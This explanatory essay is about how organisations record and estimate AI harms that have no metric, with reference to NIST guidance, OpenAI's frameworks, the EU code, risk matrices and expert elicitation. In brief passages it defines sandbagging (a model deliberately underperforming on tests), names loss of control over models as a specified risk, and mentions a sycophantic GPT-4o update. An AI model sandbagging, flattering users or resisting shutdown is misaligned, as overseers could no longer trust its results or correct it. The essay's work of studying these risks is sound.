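The argument for a short list of measurable risks is practical. A company can promise to hold back any model that scores above a set level on a test, and outsiders can check whether it kept that promise, which they can't do with a promise to take teenage friendships seriously. A safety team with a list of 90 risks may also review none of them properly.

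Such a list depends on which tests researchers happen to have built, and writing exam questions about chemistry is much easier than finding out how a chatbot changes a friendship. A harm missing from the list also has no budget and nobody responsible for it, so it will probably stay unmeasured.

### What NIST wants organisations to record

Under Measure 1.1 of the AI RMF, an organisation chooses metrics for its most significant identified risks first, and documents the risks that it "will not – or cannot" measure. This order means that someone has to judge how much a harm matters before asking how easy it is to measure. In its playbook, NIST suggests that organisations justify each decision not to measure a risk and list the metrics they considered but did not use.

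It is useful for the register to distinguish harms that a company cannot measure from those it chooses not to measure. The chatbot company cannot measure how much practice at settling quarrels pupils lose, because no test exists. It could follow 2,000 pupils for a year to find out whether heavy users sleep less, but it might decide that the study would cost too much. If the register gives that reason, a parent or regulator can argue that the company should pay for the study.

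NIST's profile for generative AI systems such as chatbots, AI 600-1, calls on organisations to track and document the risks they cannot measure quantitatively and to explain why they cannot, for example because of technical limits or a lack of resources (action MS-1.1-009). It also calls on them to include these risks when they judge marginal risk, which is the risk a system adds to what people already face.

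Pupils already take their quarrels to online forums, where strangers may insult them. Without that last instruction, the company could compare the chatbot with these forums only on harms it can measure, such as abusive replies, and the chatbot would look safer. The comparison would leave out the possibility that pupils come to depend on a chatbot that is always available and usually takes their side.

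Under Measure 3.2, organisations should then consider ways to track risks that are hard to assess or have no metric yet. NIST's suggestions include letting people contest faulty outputs, paying outsiders who report problems, interviewing users and consulting the people affected. Organisations should also decide who is responsible for the tracking.

### Asking for the rate of an unmeasured harm

In its playbook advice on Measure 3.2, NIST also suggests that organisations document how often a hard-to-measure risk occurs and how severe it is, and use this information when they allocate resources or decide whether to go ahead with the next version. This is odd, because the chatbot company could only know how often the harm occurred if it had already measured it.

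The request makes sense for harms that people can count after release, because NIST refers to decisions about later versions of a system, when an earlier version has already been in use. For example, a company whose tutoring app may widen the gap between rich and poor pupils could have a year of exam results before it approves the second version.

An organisation can write down a rough judgement of a harm that has no metric, but it may be tempted to record something it can count instead. Suppose 40 parents complain in a year that a chatbot has come between their children and their friends, and a manager enters "40 a year" as the rate of harm. That is the rate of complaints, and the number of affected families may be very different. If half of them complain, 80 families are affected, and if only one in 100 complains, the number is 4,000. Some of the complaints may also be mistaken.

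When people disagree about whether something is a harm, a single severity score mainly reflects the view of whoever assigned it. In the case of the chatbot that imitates a dead mother, the daughter would score the severity at zero and the son would score it high. An average would represent neither view, so the register should contain both scores and the reasons for them.

NIST's request therefore makes sense if it means an honest judgement, with a range and a note on the organisation's confidence. The playbook does not state this, so a reader could easily think it requires a figure.

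NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announced a draft guide to managing technology risks across a whole organisation, including risks from "super intelligence". The guide also encourages organisations to quantify risks in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can compare them with other business risks. The company could then record its own bad press instead of the harm to pupils' friendships, as it could under ISO 31000, so it should keep a separate column for harm to other people.

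### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) explains how the company prepares for severe harm from its most advanced models. The framework has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI tests its major new models for these capabilities before release. If a model reaches the "High" level, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before releasing the model.

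OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria. The table applies them to the pupils' quarrels.

| Criterion | What OpenAI means by it | The pupils' quarrels |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can identify how the capability would cause severe harm | There is a plausible path, but to a milder harm |
| Measurable | Tests of the model closely track its potential to cause the harm | No such test exists |
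| Severe | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | No |
| Net new | Nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021 | Arguable, since pupils had forums but no tireless personal adviser |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly put it right | No; it builds up slowly, and pupils can probably relearn the habit |

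Most societal harms would fail for similar reasons, though some could be severe enough in financial terms. If ChatGPT cost each of its 1.2 billion weekly users $170 in lost work or medical treatment, the total would be about $200 billion, which would count as severe. But a loss of $170 would be hard to detect in any one person and might take years to build up, so the harm would probably fail on measurability and speed.

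The criteria suit the framework's purpose fairly well. Nobody can recall an engineered virus, so safeguards against one must be ready before a model's release, whereas OpenAI could withdraw a flattering chatbot within days. The company also notes that its other safety work covers many harms below its severity threshold.

OpenAI leaves some room for risks it can't yet measure. Its "Research Categories" contain capabilities that fail the five criteria but could cause or contribute to severe harm. One is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Another covers nuclear and radiological threats, which OpenAI cannot fully study because much of the necessary information is classified. The company promised to develop better tests in these areas. A risk without a metric can get attention and money under this framework, but only if it could lead to harm on the scale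 of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars.

### What happened to persuasion

OpenAI released a beta version of the framework in December 2023. The beta tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and models' ability to act on their own. Version 2 stopped tracking persuasion and did not make it a Research Category.

Before the change, OpenAI had tested persuasion by comparing its models' arguments with those that people posted on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. Several models were more persuasive than roughly 80% to 90% of the human writers. But a model that wins arguments on a forum can't necessarily swing an election, so the score may not have tracked the harm closely enough to meet OpenAI's own criterion.

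The company gave other reasons, arguing that persuasion risks did not fit the framework's criteria, which it had designed around severe harm, and that many such risks needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". As examples of its contribution, it cited its work on a technical standard for showing where online content comes from and its support for state legislation on the subject in Florida and California.

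In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI announced that it would now handle persuasion through the Model Spec (its published rules for how models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as covert influence operations.

Shyam Krishna, who leads research on AI policy at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to be changing its approach and might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, objected that its updated framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, meaning models trained further for a particular purpose. He called this a quiet reduction in OpenAI's commitments, although he was glad overall about the update.

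In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answered OpenAI's argument. He agreed that some aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but did not think this excused the company from acting. He pointed to the old framework's highest level for persuasion, "Critical", which described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Labeling such a model's messages as AI-generated would be poor protection, because people in a long conversation with a chatbot already know they are talking to an AI.

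Mowshowitz makes a strong case against leaving persuasion out of the Research Categories, which OpenAI created for dangers that might become severe and that nobody can yet measure well. Extreme persuasion seems to fit that description. His case against removing persuasion from the Tracked Categories is weaker, because nobody had shown that the existing tests could give warning of an extremely persuasive model.

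Because the framework leaves out persuasion, it sets no level of persuasiveness at which OpenAI must add safeguards, and it does not require a test of persuasion before a major release. The company's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews safeguards for tracked risks, has no duty under the framework to review persuasion.

It is doubtful that OpenAI's other rules can fill the gap. Ten days after OpenAI published version 2, its sycophantic update to GPT‑4o reached all users. Flattery is different from political persuasion, but the episode is evidence that a written rule, in this case the Model Spec's rule against flattery, can exist for months without anyone checking whether a new model follows it.

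Version 2 appears to be the latest edition of the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI has not added persuasion back to it. However, the EU's rules for general-purpose models have since required OpenAI to address a closely related risk in a separate document.

### The EU code's two lists

The Safety and Security chapter of the GPAI Code combines a short compulsory list with a much wider one. The short list contains four "specified" risks, which every company that signs the chapter must assess:

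- attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials;
- loss of control, in which humans can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do.

The European Commission's text names five types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. When companies compile their own lists of possible risks, they must draw on the text's examples, which include public mental health, democratic processes, discrimination, privacy, the environment, economic security, the concentration of power, and false or hateful content.

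The Code requires a company to include manipulation on its final list of systemic risks, but the company can leave out public mental health if it considers that risk and decides that it does not qualify. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant effect on the EU market and be able to spread widely.

The requirement about advanced capabilities is the one a company could most easily cite to exclude a social harm. The maker of a popular chatbot could argue that people also become dependent on much weaker chatbots, so the risk is not specific to its best model. A critic could answer that a more capable model holds better conversations and attracts more users, which makes dependence more likely and more common. The Code gives the critic some support, because it treats a risk as more likely to be systemic if it grows with a model's capabilities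 or reach.

The Code is also more open to slow harms than OpenAI's criteria. A risk that develops quickly or is hard to reverse is more likely to qualify, but neither feature is required. The introductory principles state that precaution is particularly important when scientific data does not yet permit a complete assessment. This principle guides how the Code is interpreted, but it doesn't oblige a company to add any particular harm to its list.

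A company can take a harm without a metric through the Code's whole process. If it identifies a risk from the wider list, it must write scenarios for the risk and estimate its probability and severity, in words if necessary. It must also decide how much of the risk is acceptable. If measurable levels do not suit the risk, the Code allows the company to use something else.

The split between the lists was partly a political choice. The first draft of the Code, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination as a main risk, and later drafts moved it to the optional list. Discrimination is at least as easy to measure as loss of control, so a lack of metrics can't fully explain the move. Supporters of a short list could reply that other EU laws already prohibit discrimination, while few laws address a model that escapes its developer's control.

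The Code requires less documentation than NIST's guidance recommends. Companies must send the EU's AI Office a report that describes how they looked for risks from the wider list and justifies the ones they identified, but the Code does not clearly require them to name each risk they dropped and explain why. NIST's Measure 1.1 is voluntary, but an organisation that follows it must document every risk it identifies but does not measure.

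### Two company responses on manipulation

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in 2026, sets out how the company meets its duties under the EU Code and a California law on advanced AI. It covers all four specified risks, including manipulation, which is now back on one of OpenAI's official lists of risks. OpenAI defines manipulation as the distortion of human behaviour, including through influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion.

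OpenAI's section on manipulation is very short. For cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, OpenAI describes three tiers of capability with examples and estimates the severity and probability of harm. For manipulation, it provides no tiers and calls its approach "exploratory". It argues that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation risks better than testing beforehand.

An influence operation may consist of 500 fake accounts that each post something harmless, such as a complaint about the price of bread. A test of the model would find nothing wrong with any single post, but an investigator who could see all the accounts might notice that one person controls them. Some manipulation takes place within a single conversation, though, and developers can study that before release by asking volunteers to talk to the model.

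OpenAI's approach is also hard to reconcile with the Code, which calls for measurable tiers for each of the four specified risks and allows other criteria only for other risks. The published framework is a summary of a longer document, so OpenAI may have told the AI Office more than it has told the public. OpenAI's position is understandable if nobody knows how to define a sensible tier. An arbitrary tier could be worse than none, because a company that stayed below it could claim to be safe.

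The framework's general definition of systemic risk includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion in damage or losses, "arising from a single incident". These thresholds are far lower than those in the Preparedness Framework, but a slow loss of trust in elections does not arise from a single incident. The definition does not limit systemic risk to single incidents of this size, so OpenAI can include manipulation without counting deaths or financial losses.

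In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations over the course of their interactions with it, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

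Researchers can test part of that definition. For example, they can give volunteers a decision about savings, let half of them discuss it with a model instructed to mislead them, and compare the two groups' choices. If 30% of the volunteers who talked to the model choose the bad investment, compared with 20% of the others, the model has raised the share of bad choices by 10 percentage points. The experiment can't show whether the same model would cause severe harm across a country. Someone has to judge that, and reasonable people could set very different thresholds for severe harm.

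A threshold that depends partly on judgement still has an advantage over no threshold, because Google DeepMind has to consider before release whether a model has reached it, and outsiders can ask to see the evidence. OpenAI's reliance on monitoring would be more convincing if the company also stated what it would have to observe before restricting a model.

### When a government changes the list

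In July 2025, the White House issued an instruction to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI RMF. It said this would protect free speech and keep ideology out of AI.

In the 2023 framework, the instruction most clearly affects Govern 3, under which organisations should prioritise diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in their workforce when they manage AI risks. The generative AI profile could lose more if NIST applies the same instruction there, because two of its 12 risk categories are information integrity and environmental impacts.

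Supporters of the change have a reasonable concern about misinformation, because people disagree about what the word covers and even voluntary official guidance can push companies to restrict lawful speech. This is a good reason to define the term carefully or record the disagreement about it, but a weaker reason to remove the subject, since a company can list false medical advice as a risk without deleting anyone's posts.

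A government can evidently take a harm off a list even when the harm is fairly easy to measure. The instruction on climate change cannot be due to a lack of metrics, because data centres have electricity meters and engineers can estimate the emissions from generating the power.

Measure 1.1 applies to risks that an organisation has already identified. If a team uses NIST's text as a prompt and the text no longer mentions misinformation, the team may never consider that risk. Its risk register would then have no entry for misinformation, not even one marked "unmeasured", and a reader would not know that anything was missing.

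NIST has not finished revising its framework, so *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), including Measures 1.1 and 3.2, remains the current version. NIST announced a draft of version 2.0 in December 2026 with the same four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. It plans to update the playbook after it has revised the framework.

An organisation can protect its register from changes to outside frameworks by recording where each concern came from. If NIST rewords its list of risks, an entry based only on that list may lose its justification, but a record that a school counsellor raised the concern in October will still be a reason to keep it.

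### A model register entry

A risk register is an organisation's running record of its risks, how it assesses them and who is responsible for each. A poor entry for the pupils' quarrels might read: "Impact on wellbeing. Likelihood: unknown. Mitigation: monitor." This entry doesn't describe a recognisable harm or assign anyone a task or a deadline.

The chatbot company could write a better one. Suppose that it plans to release the chatbot on 1 February 2027.

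| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Description | Pupils ask the chatbot to settle their quarrels. It takes their side or writes their replies, so they get less practice at talking to friends, and some lose friendships they could have repaired. |
| Who raised it | A school counsellor and two members of our pupil panel, October 2026. A third member disagreed, because she thinks the advice helps shy pupils speak up. |
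| Why there is no metric | No accepted test measures how well pupils settle quarrels in daily life. We considered counting each pupil's friends but rejected this, because a pupil can have many friends and still avoid every disagreement. |
| Rate and severity | Rate unknown. Probably mild for most pupils but serious for those with few friends. Low confidence. |
| Proxy signs | The share of pupils who talked to their friend about their last quarrel before asking anyone or anything else for advice; the share of conversations about quarrels in which the chatbot writes the pupil's reply; reports from counsellors at ten schools. |
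| Owner | The head of youth safety, who can switch off the writing of replies without anyone else's approval. |
| Review date | 1 May 2027, then every six months. |
| What would trigger action | The share of pupils who talk to their friend first falls by at least 10 percentage points more at schools with the chatbot than at similar schools without it, or counsellors at three of the ten schools independently report the problem. |
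| Action | Within 14 days, the owner switches off the writing of replies or publishes a reason for leaving it on. |

The survey needs a starting point, so the company has to ask its question before release. Suppose it surveys 1,000 pupils at schools that will get the chatbot and 1,000 at similar schools that will not, and that 60% in each group talked to their friend first. It then surveys the same number of pupils at the review. If the chatbot has no effect, chance will make the change in one group differ from the change in the other by up to about

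1.96 × √(4 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000) ≈ 0.06,

or 6 percentage points, in 95% of such comparisons. Pupils at the same school tend to resemble one another, so the true margin is wider. A trigger of 10 points allows for some of this, although a company that surveyed only a few schools would need a larger gap or more schools.

The proxy signs do not measure the harm. One pupil might talk to her friend first and make the quarrel worse, while another might ask the chatbot first, calm down and apologise. Crossing the trigger would therefore not prove that the chatbot had damaged friendships, but it would give the owner enough reason to change a feature that the company can easily restore later.

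The owner's authority matters as much as the choice of signs. She should be able to act without the product team's permission, because that team's targets may depend on pupils using the chatbot more. The company should also name a deputy, because an entry can easily go unread for a year after its owner changes jobs.

The review should check the signs and whether the reason for the missing metric still holds. If psychologists publish a good test of how teenagers handle conflict, the company can adopt it and rewrite the entry. If several reviews find no sign of trouble, the owner may want to close the entry, but she should first ask the counsellor and the pupils who raised the concern whether they agree.

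## Estimating a risk without reliable numbers

The register entry for the pupils' quarrels lists the rate of harm as unknown. The maker of a school chatbot may leave the rate as unknown, but Measure 3.4 of the GPAI Code's Safety and Security chapter requires developers that have signed the chapter to estimate the probability and severity of every systemic risk they identify.

Under the European Commission's Code, companies may use almost any kind of risk estimate. It can be qualitative (in words), quantitative (in measured amounts) or semi-quantitative (usually scores, such as 1 to 5, that stand for words or bands). The Code's examples include a single label, such as "moderate" or "critical", a pair of labels, such as unlikely for probability and high for impact, and a pair of ranges, one for probability in per cent and one for damage in euros. Companies may also use a probability distribution.

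A one-word estimate such as "moderate" could therefore satisfy the rule on format. It would be harder to reconcile with the rest of the Code, which asks for state-of-the-art methods and a safety margin that allows for uncertainties, such as how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. Nobody can check whether "moderate" was accurate unless the company defined the word in writing beforehand.

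### Verbal scales

In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but a reader at the State Department took the phrase to mean much lower odds. When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

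The usual remedy is to publish a range for each word. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for instance, uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. The problem returns if the ranges are defined carelessly. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, cites a car safety standard that gives one rank to situations most drivers meet "a few times a year" and the next rank to those an average driver meets at least once a month. A situation that comes up six times a year could get either rank, and in a borderline case, a difference of one rank can halve the work needed to develop the product.

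Words for severity are worse, because people disagree about the harm as well as the word. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that curators of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm, often rate the severity of the same incident differently. A product team rating an event in advance has less information than these trained curators, who rate events that have already happened.

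### How a risk matrix misleads

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes a common form of risk matrix for general-purpose AI, in which a team scores each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for severity, then multiplies the two scores. A likelihood score of 1 might mean a chance below 1% and a score of 5 a chance above 90%, while severity might range from a mild inconvenience to a death or $10 million in damage. The team then works first on the risks with the highest combined scores.

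Suppose a company rates two harms this way.

| | Harm A | Harm B |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Unlikely, 1% to 10% (score 2) | Possible, 10% to 50% (score 3) |
| People affected if it happens | 10,000 to 100,000 (score 4) | 1,000 to 10,000 (score 3) |
| Matrix score | 2 × 4 = 8 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| Expected toll | 100 to 10,000 people | 100 to 5,000 people |

The expected toll is the probability of a harm multiplied by the number of people affected. Harm B gets the higher score, yet its expected toll is at best no lower than A's and at worst half as high. The two tolls could also be further apart than the bands show. If A has an 8% chance of affecting 80,000 people and B has a 15% chance of affecting 2,000, their expected tolls are 6,400 and 300, but the company would still deal with B first.

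Multiplying the scores is a mistake because, as Krisper explains, scores like these are ordinal, meaning they give only an order, like places in a race. Replacing "unlikely" and "high" with 2 and 4 doesn't make them quantities that can be multiplied. In this example, each step up in severity means ten times as many people, yet the step from 3 to 4 raises the score by only a third. Adding the scores would be more sensible, because when every step multiplies the real quantity by about the same factor, the scores behave like exponents. Both harms would then tie at 6, which is about as precise a comparison as the bands can support.

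The best-known critique, Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), shows mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. It also shows that matrices can be "worse than useless" when likelier harms tend to be milder. For example, a two-by-two matrix might split both probability and the share of users affected at 50%. A harm with a 70% chance of affecting 5% of users and another with a 5% chance of affecting 70% are each high on one scale, so both are rated medium. Each would affect 3.5% of users in expectation. A third harm, with a 40% chance of affecting 40% of users, is rated low because it is low on both scales, although it would affect 16% of users in expectation.

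Mild social harms often tend to be common and grave ones rare, a pattern that risk matrices handle poorly. Frequent small losses are especially easy to underrate. Krisper repeats an example from Cox in which one machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, the first would arguably rate as medium risk and the second as high, though the first loses 52.5 pounds a week. A chatbot that slightly misleads millions of people is more like the first machine, because each harm is small but there are many of them.

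*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review written for firms that aim to build AI as capable as people, strongly recommends risk matrices because they are easy to use and let managers compare different kinds of risk. It also warns that the ratings depend on how finely a team describes its risks. If a team splits "makes teenagers lonelier" into a separate entry for each of 20 countries, every entry may get a lower rating even though the total number of lonely teenagers is the same.

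People often apply risk matrices badly, even by the method's own rules. JPT's *Risk management*, an article for petroleum engineers, reports that most of the published work it covers coloured the cells inconsistently, so that some "red" cells carried less risk than some "yellow" ones. In *Warnings based on risk matrices*, Taggart and Wilke (2025) try to fix the method's flaws for public warnings at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, and they propose a consistent way to evaluate the warnings afterwards. Forecasters are well placed to evaluate warnings because they soon learn whether a storm came, whereas a company that rates the risk of lost friendships may never learn whether any were lost.

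A matrix is still a reasonable way to start a group discussion, and a company can avoid the worst errors by writing the actual bands in the cells instead of scores, as in the Code's third example. If the resulting ranges overlap as much as those of A and B, the team should record that it can't tell which risk is larger.

Another option is to rank harms without estimating their size. Vei and colleagues rank types of AI harm from ordinal severity ratings of reported incidents. Their index measures how concentrated the ratings are, and it is highest for political and physical harms. This approach avoids invented precision, but it depends on reported incidents, so it offers little help with harms that haven't happened yet or that nobody noticed.

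### Asking experts for numbers

When records are missing, risk analysts in fields such as nuclear power ask experts for estimates under fixed rules, a practice known as expert elicitation. One widely used set of rules is the IDEA protocol, short for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. The chatbot company could apply it to the pupils' quarrels as follows:

1. Write a question that events can settle. "Will the chatbot harm friendships?" won't do. "A year after release, by how many percentage points will the share of pupils who talk to their friend first have fallen, compared with similar schools?" will.
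2. Ask calibration questions, to which the organisers know the answers. An expert who gives 20 ranges and is 90% sure of each should be right about 18 times. One who is right 11 times is overconfident, and it is better for her to learn this before she starts.
3. Collect separate estimates. Each expert privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest, a best guess, and her confidence that the truth lies between the two extremes, with reasons.
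4. Hold a discussion in which the experts compare their reasons. A facilitator asks the outliers to explain themselves, since they may know something that the others don't.
5. Collect a second round of private estimates, so that anyone can change her mind without announcing it.
6. Combine the results.

Experts choose their own levels of confidence, so the organisers have to convert the ranges to the same confidence level. A simple method is to stretch each range in proportion. If an expert's best guess is a fall of 6 points and she is 60% sure that the fall is between 3 and 12, her 90% range runs from 6 − 3 × (90/60) = 1.5 to 6 + 6 × (90/60) = 15.

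Averaging experts' estimates can hide disagreement. If five experts put the chance of a serious harm at 2% and four put it at 30%, the mean is about 14%, which none of them believes. The company should report both groups' estimates and find out why they differ.

Evidence on the accuracy of such forecasts about AI is limited and not very encouraging. In 2022, 169 people took part in a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. Some were specialists and others were "superforecasters", people with proven records of accurate prediction. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored them on 38 questions that had been resolved by mid-2025 and found that the two groups did about equally well overall. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both groups underestimated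 AI's progress on three benchmarks, covering mathematics, general knowledge and the reading of long texts.

That bias affects estimates of social harm because they usually depend on an unstated forecast of what AI will be able to do and how many people will use it. If experts expect slow progress, they'll probably expect the harm too late.

Benchmark scores are far easier to check than effects on society. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel to forecast AI's impact on human society by 2040, repeating a question it had first asked them a year earlier (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*). The new answers can show whether the panel's opinions have changed, but nobody will be able to check how accurate the forecasts were for years.

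When no measurement will ever settle a question, organisers can ask people to predict what a future panel will conclude. In 2025 the institute asked members of its panel what share of the panel would describe AI progress as "rapid" at the end of 2030. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. It changed the wording after critics objected that the figure was a forecast of a vote, not the probability of an event. A company could use the same method for the pupils' quarrels, with a panel of counsellors, provided it described the result as a forecast of the panel's vote.

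### Building a model from scenarios

Experts find it easier to estimate the parts of a risk than the whole. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, December 2025) sets out a six-step method based on this idea. Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit, and several partners developed the method on cyberattacks.

The modellers start by choosing scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a method, such as a gang that breaks into a small firm's network and demands a ransom. They then split each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. They use incident reports, case studies and expert review to estimate these factors for attackers who get no real help from AI. Next they pick indicators of AI's ability, which so far have always been benchmarks.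 Experts then estimate what each factor would become if the attackers had an AI that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. Finally, a computer combines the estimates.

With invented figures, the calculation for a world without useful AI might be

100 gangs × 20 attempts × 5% × $200,000 = $20 million a year,

and with AI

120 gangs × 25 attempts × 8% × $220,000 = $52.8 million a year.

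No factor rises by more than 60%, but the damage is 2.6 times as high. Someone looking at the factors one at a time could easily miss the size of the increase.

In practice, experts give a range for each factor instead of a single figure. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a random value from each of one expert's ranges, multiplies the values together, and repeats this many times across all the experts. The resulting spread of possible totals keeps the disagreement between experts visible.

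#### What happened when the team tried it

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, ranging from amateur phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving away money or passwords) to espionage by states. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. A single scenario required 50 estimates from each expert, for ten factors at five levels of AI ability, so the nine experts covered only the ransom attack on small firms. For the remaining scenarios, the team prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different specialists and produce the estimates, and a human expert looked them over for implausible values.

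In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated damage was higher with the AI of autumn 2025 than without AI, and in the other two it appeared to be lower. The team attributes the lower estimates partly to the simulated specialists, who expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers and tended to give narrower ranges than those in the original data. The main result is therefore largely a summary of one language model's guesses. People also estimated one of the scenarios, and they expected a much larger increase than the simulated specialists did, sometimes more than ten times as large.

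The human estimates had problems too. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the level without AI, which the expert had apparently overlooked, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The indicators also did not closely match the risks. AI raised the risk most in the phishing scenario, but both benchmarks test hacking and neither tests the ability to deceive people.

Murray and colleagues rightly advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, but they did learn where the experts disagreed. Estimates of probabilities were fairly close, while estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, varied much more. A team with money for one more study would therefore know to spend it on the quantities, which it could not have learned from a rating of "high".

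#### Would it work for social harm?

In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues expect the method to extend to harmful manipulation, which they think also has an actor, a series of steps and a measurable harm. They make no such claim for bias or labour market disruption, whose effects spread gradually through society.

Their optimism about manipulation is only partly convincing. An influence campaign has an actor and steps, since someone must write the posts, avoid detection, reach voters and change their minds. But researchers struggle to detect whether a campaign changed any votes, whereas a ransom is an amount of money. They have no good figure for the effect of campaigns without AI, so the final factor would be almost pure judgement. The model could still help a company see which steps its safeguards affect.

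The benefits tool presents the opposite case. It has no attacker, so the cyber model doesn't fit, but part of the chain of harm is easy to calculate. Suppose that staff review 1,000 claimants a year and that 10% to 20% of them miss the 14-day deadline and lose their payments. Of these, 20% to 40% fall behind with the rent, and 2% to 10% of that group lose their homes as a result. The lowest values give

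1,000 × 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.02 = 0.4 evictions a year,

and the highest give 8. If each range has a 90% chance of containing the truth and the errors are independent, a simulation would narrow this to roughly 0.7 to 4.6, because all three values are seldom extreme at once. But a recession could push all three up together, so the office would be wise to keep the wider range.

This estimate is rough, but it is far more useful than "moderate". It shows that most of the uncertainty comes from the last step, so the office should ask a housing charity about evictions before it pays for another test of the software. The estimate leaves out everyone who hears about the suspensions and stops claiming, because the office has no figure for them. For the pupils' quarrels, nobody can put a reliable number on even the first link, between using the chatbot and losing the habit of talking things through.

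### The dispute over putting numbers on rights

Supporters of quantifying risk often cite aviation, where American regulators require that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can design to that figure, and inspectors can check their work against it. Murray and colleagues hope for similar thresholds for AI. They add that modellers can learn from a prediction of ten times as much damage because it can turn out to be wrong, whereas a prediction of "significant" damage is hard to prove wrong.

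The office's 10% estimate for evictions is much easier to challenge than a rating of "moderate" would be. A debt adviser could object that a quarter of the families with serious arrears in her files lose their homes, and the office would have to change its figure or explain why not. This advantage disappears if the office publishes only the total, and it is smaller for people without time or training, since few claimants could critique a model with 50 estimates from each of nine experts.

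Critics reply that a number can make a guess look like knowledge. Fry argues that some harms of AI cannot be calculated, and draws on scholars who treat risk as a "regulatory rhetoric" that makes regulators' choices look legitimate. Fry suggests that this use of risk may help explain why Europe adopted risk-based rules for meat inspection after the mad cow disease scandal.

The criticism is fair when applied to single figures. It is weaker against ranges, because a label hides uncertainty even more than a number does. But a range covers only the uncertainty that the estimators thought to include. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates the total when rare, extreme events cause much of the damage. Their estimates also leave out any route to harm that nobody modelled.

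A deeper objection is that an estimate in money can leave out other kinds of harm. The cyber team measured everything in dollars for simplicity, although it recognised that attacks can also cause psychological harm and even deaths. Suppose the benefits office wrongly accuses 100 claimants of fraud and clears each of them within a week, without stopping any payments. The damage in euros would be close to nothing, so an office that copied the Code's example of a quantitative estimate would record almost no harm. Yet 100 people were wronged, and if most of them were singled out because they hold several jobs, the office may have discriminated against them.

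The objection to converting the harm into money is strong, but the office could still quantify the harm without putting a price on anyone's dignity. It could record that it falsely accused 100 people for up to a week each, and say who they were.

Human rights specialists use the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights to assess how grave a harm is (scale), how many people it affects (scope) and whether it can be put right (remediability). In *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI*, Raman, Chabot and Popken (2025) added likelihood and turned these criteria into tests of AI models. They had five models write about Donald Trump's false claim, in a 2024 presidential debate, that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. One concern was that a model would repeat the claim without correcting it, which would affect readers' right to information.

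Raman and colleagues built metrics for scale, scope and likelihood but not for remediability, because it depends on the organisation using the model. They judge remediability in the final analysis instead. This is sensible, but a company that copied only the metrics would leave remediability out. It could then give the same score to an error that a newspaper editor will catch the same night and a translation error in an asylum file that no one will reopen.

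Ranking harms by their effect on rights can also give different priorities from ranking them by expected toll. Under the UN principles, companies that can't address every harm at once should begin with the most severe ones and those that delay would make irreparable. For example, a 1% chance of wrongly deporting ten people has an expected toll of 0.1 people, while a certainty that 1,000 people will wait an extra day for a letter has an expected toll of 1,000, but hardly anyone would deal with the letters first.

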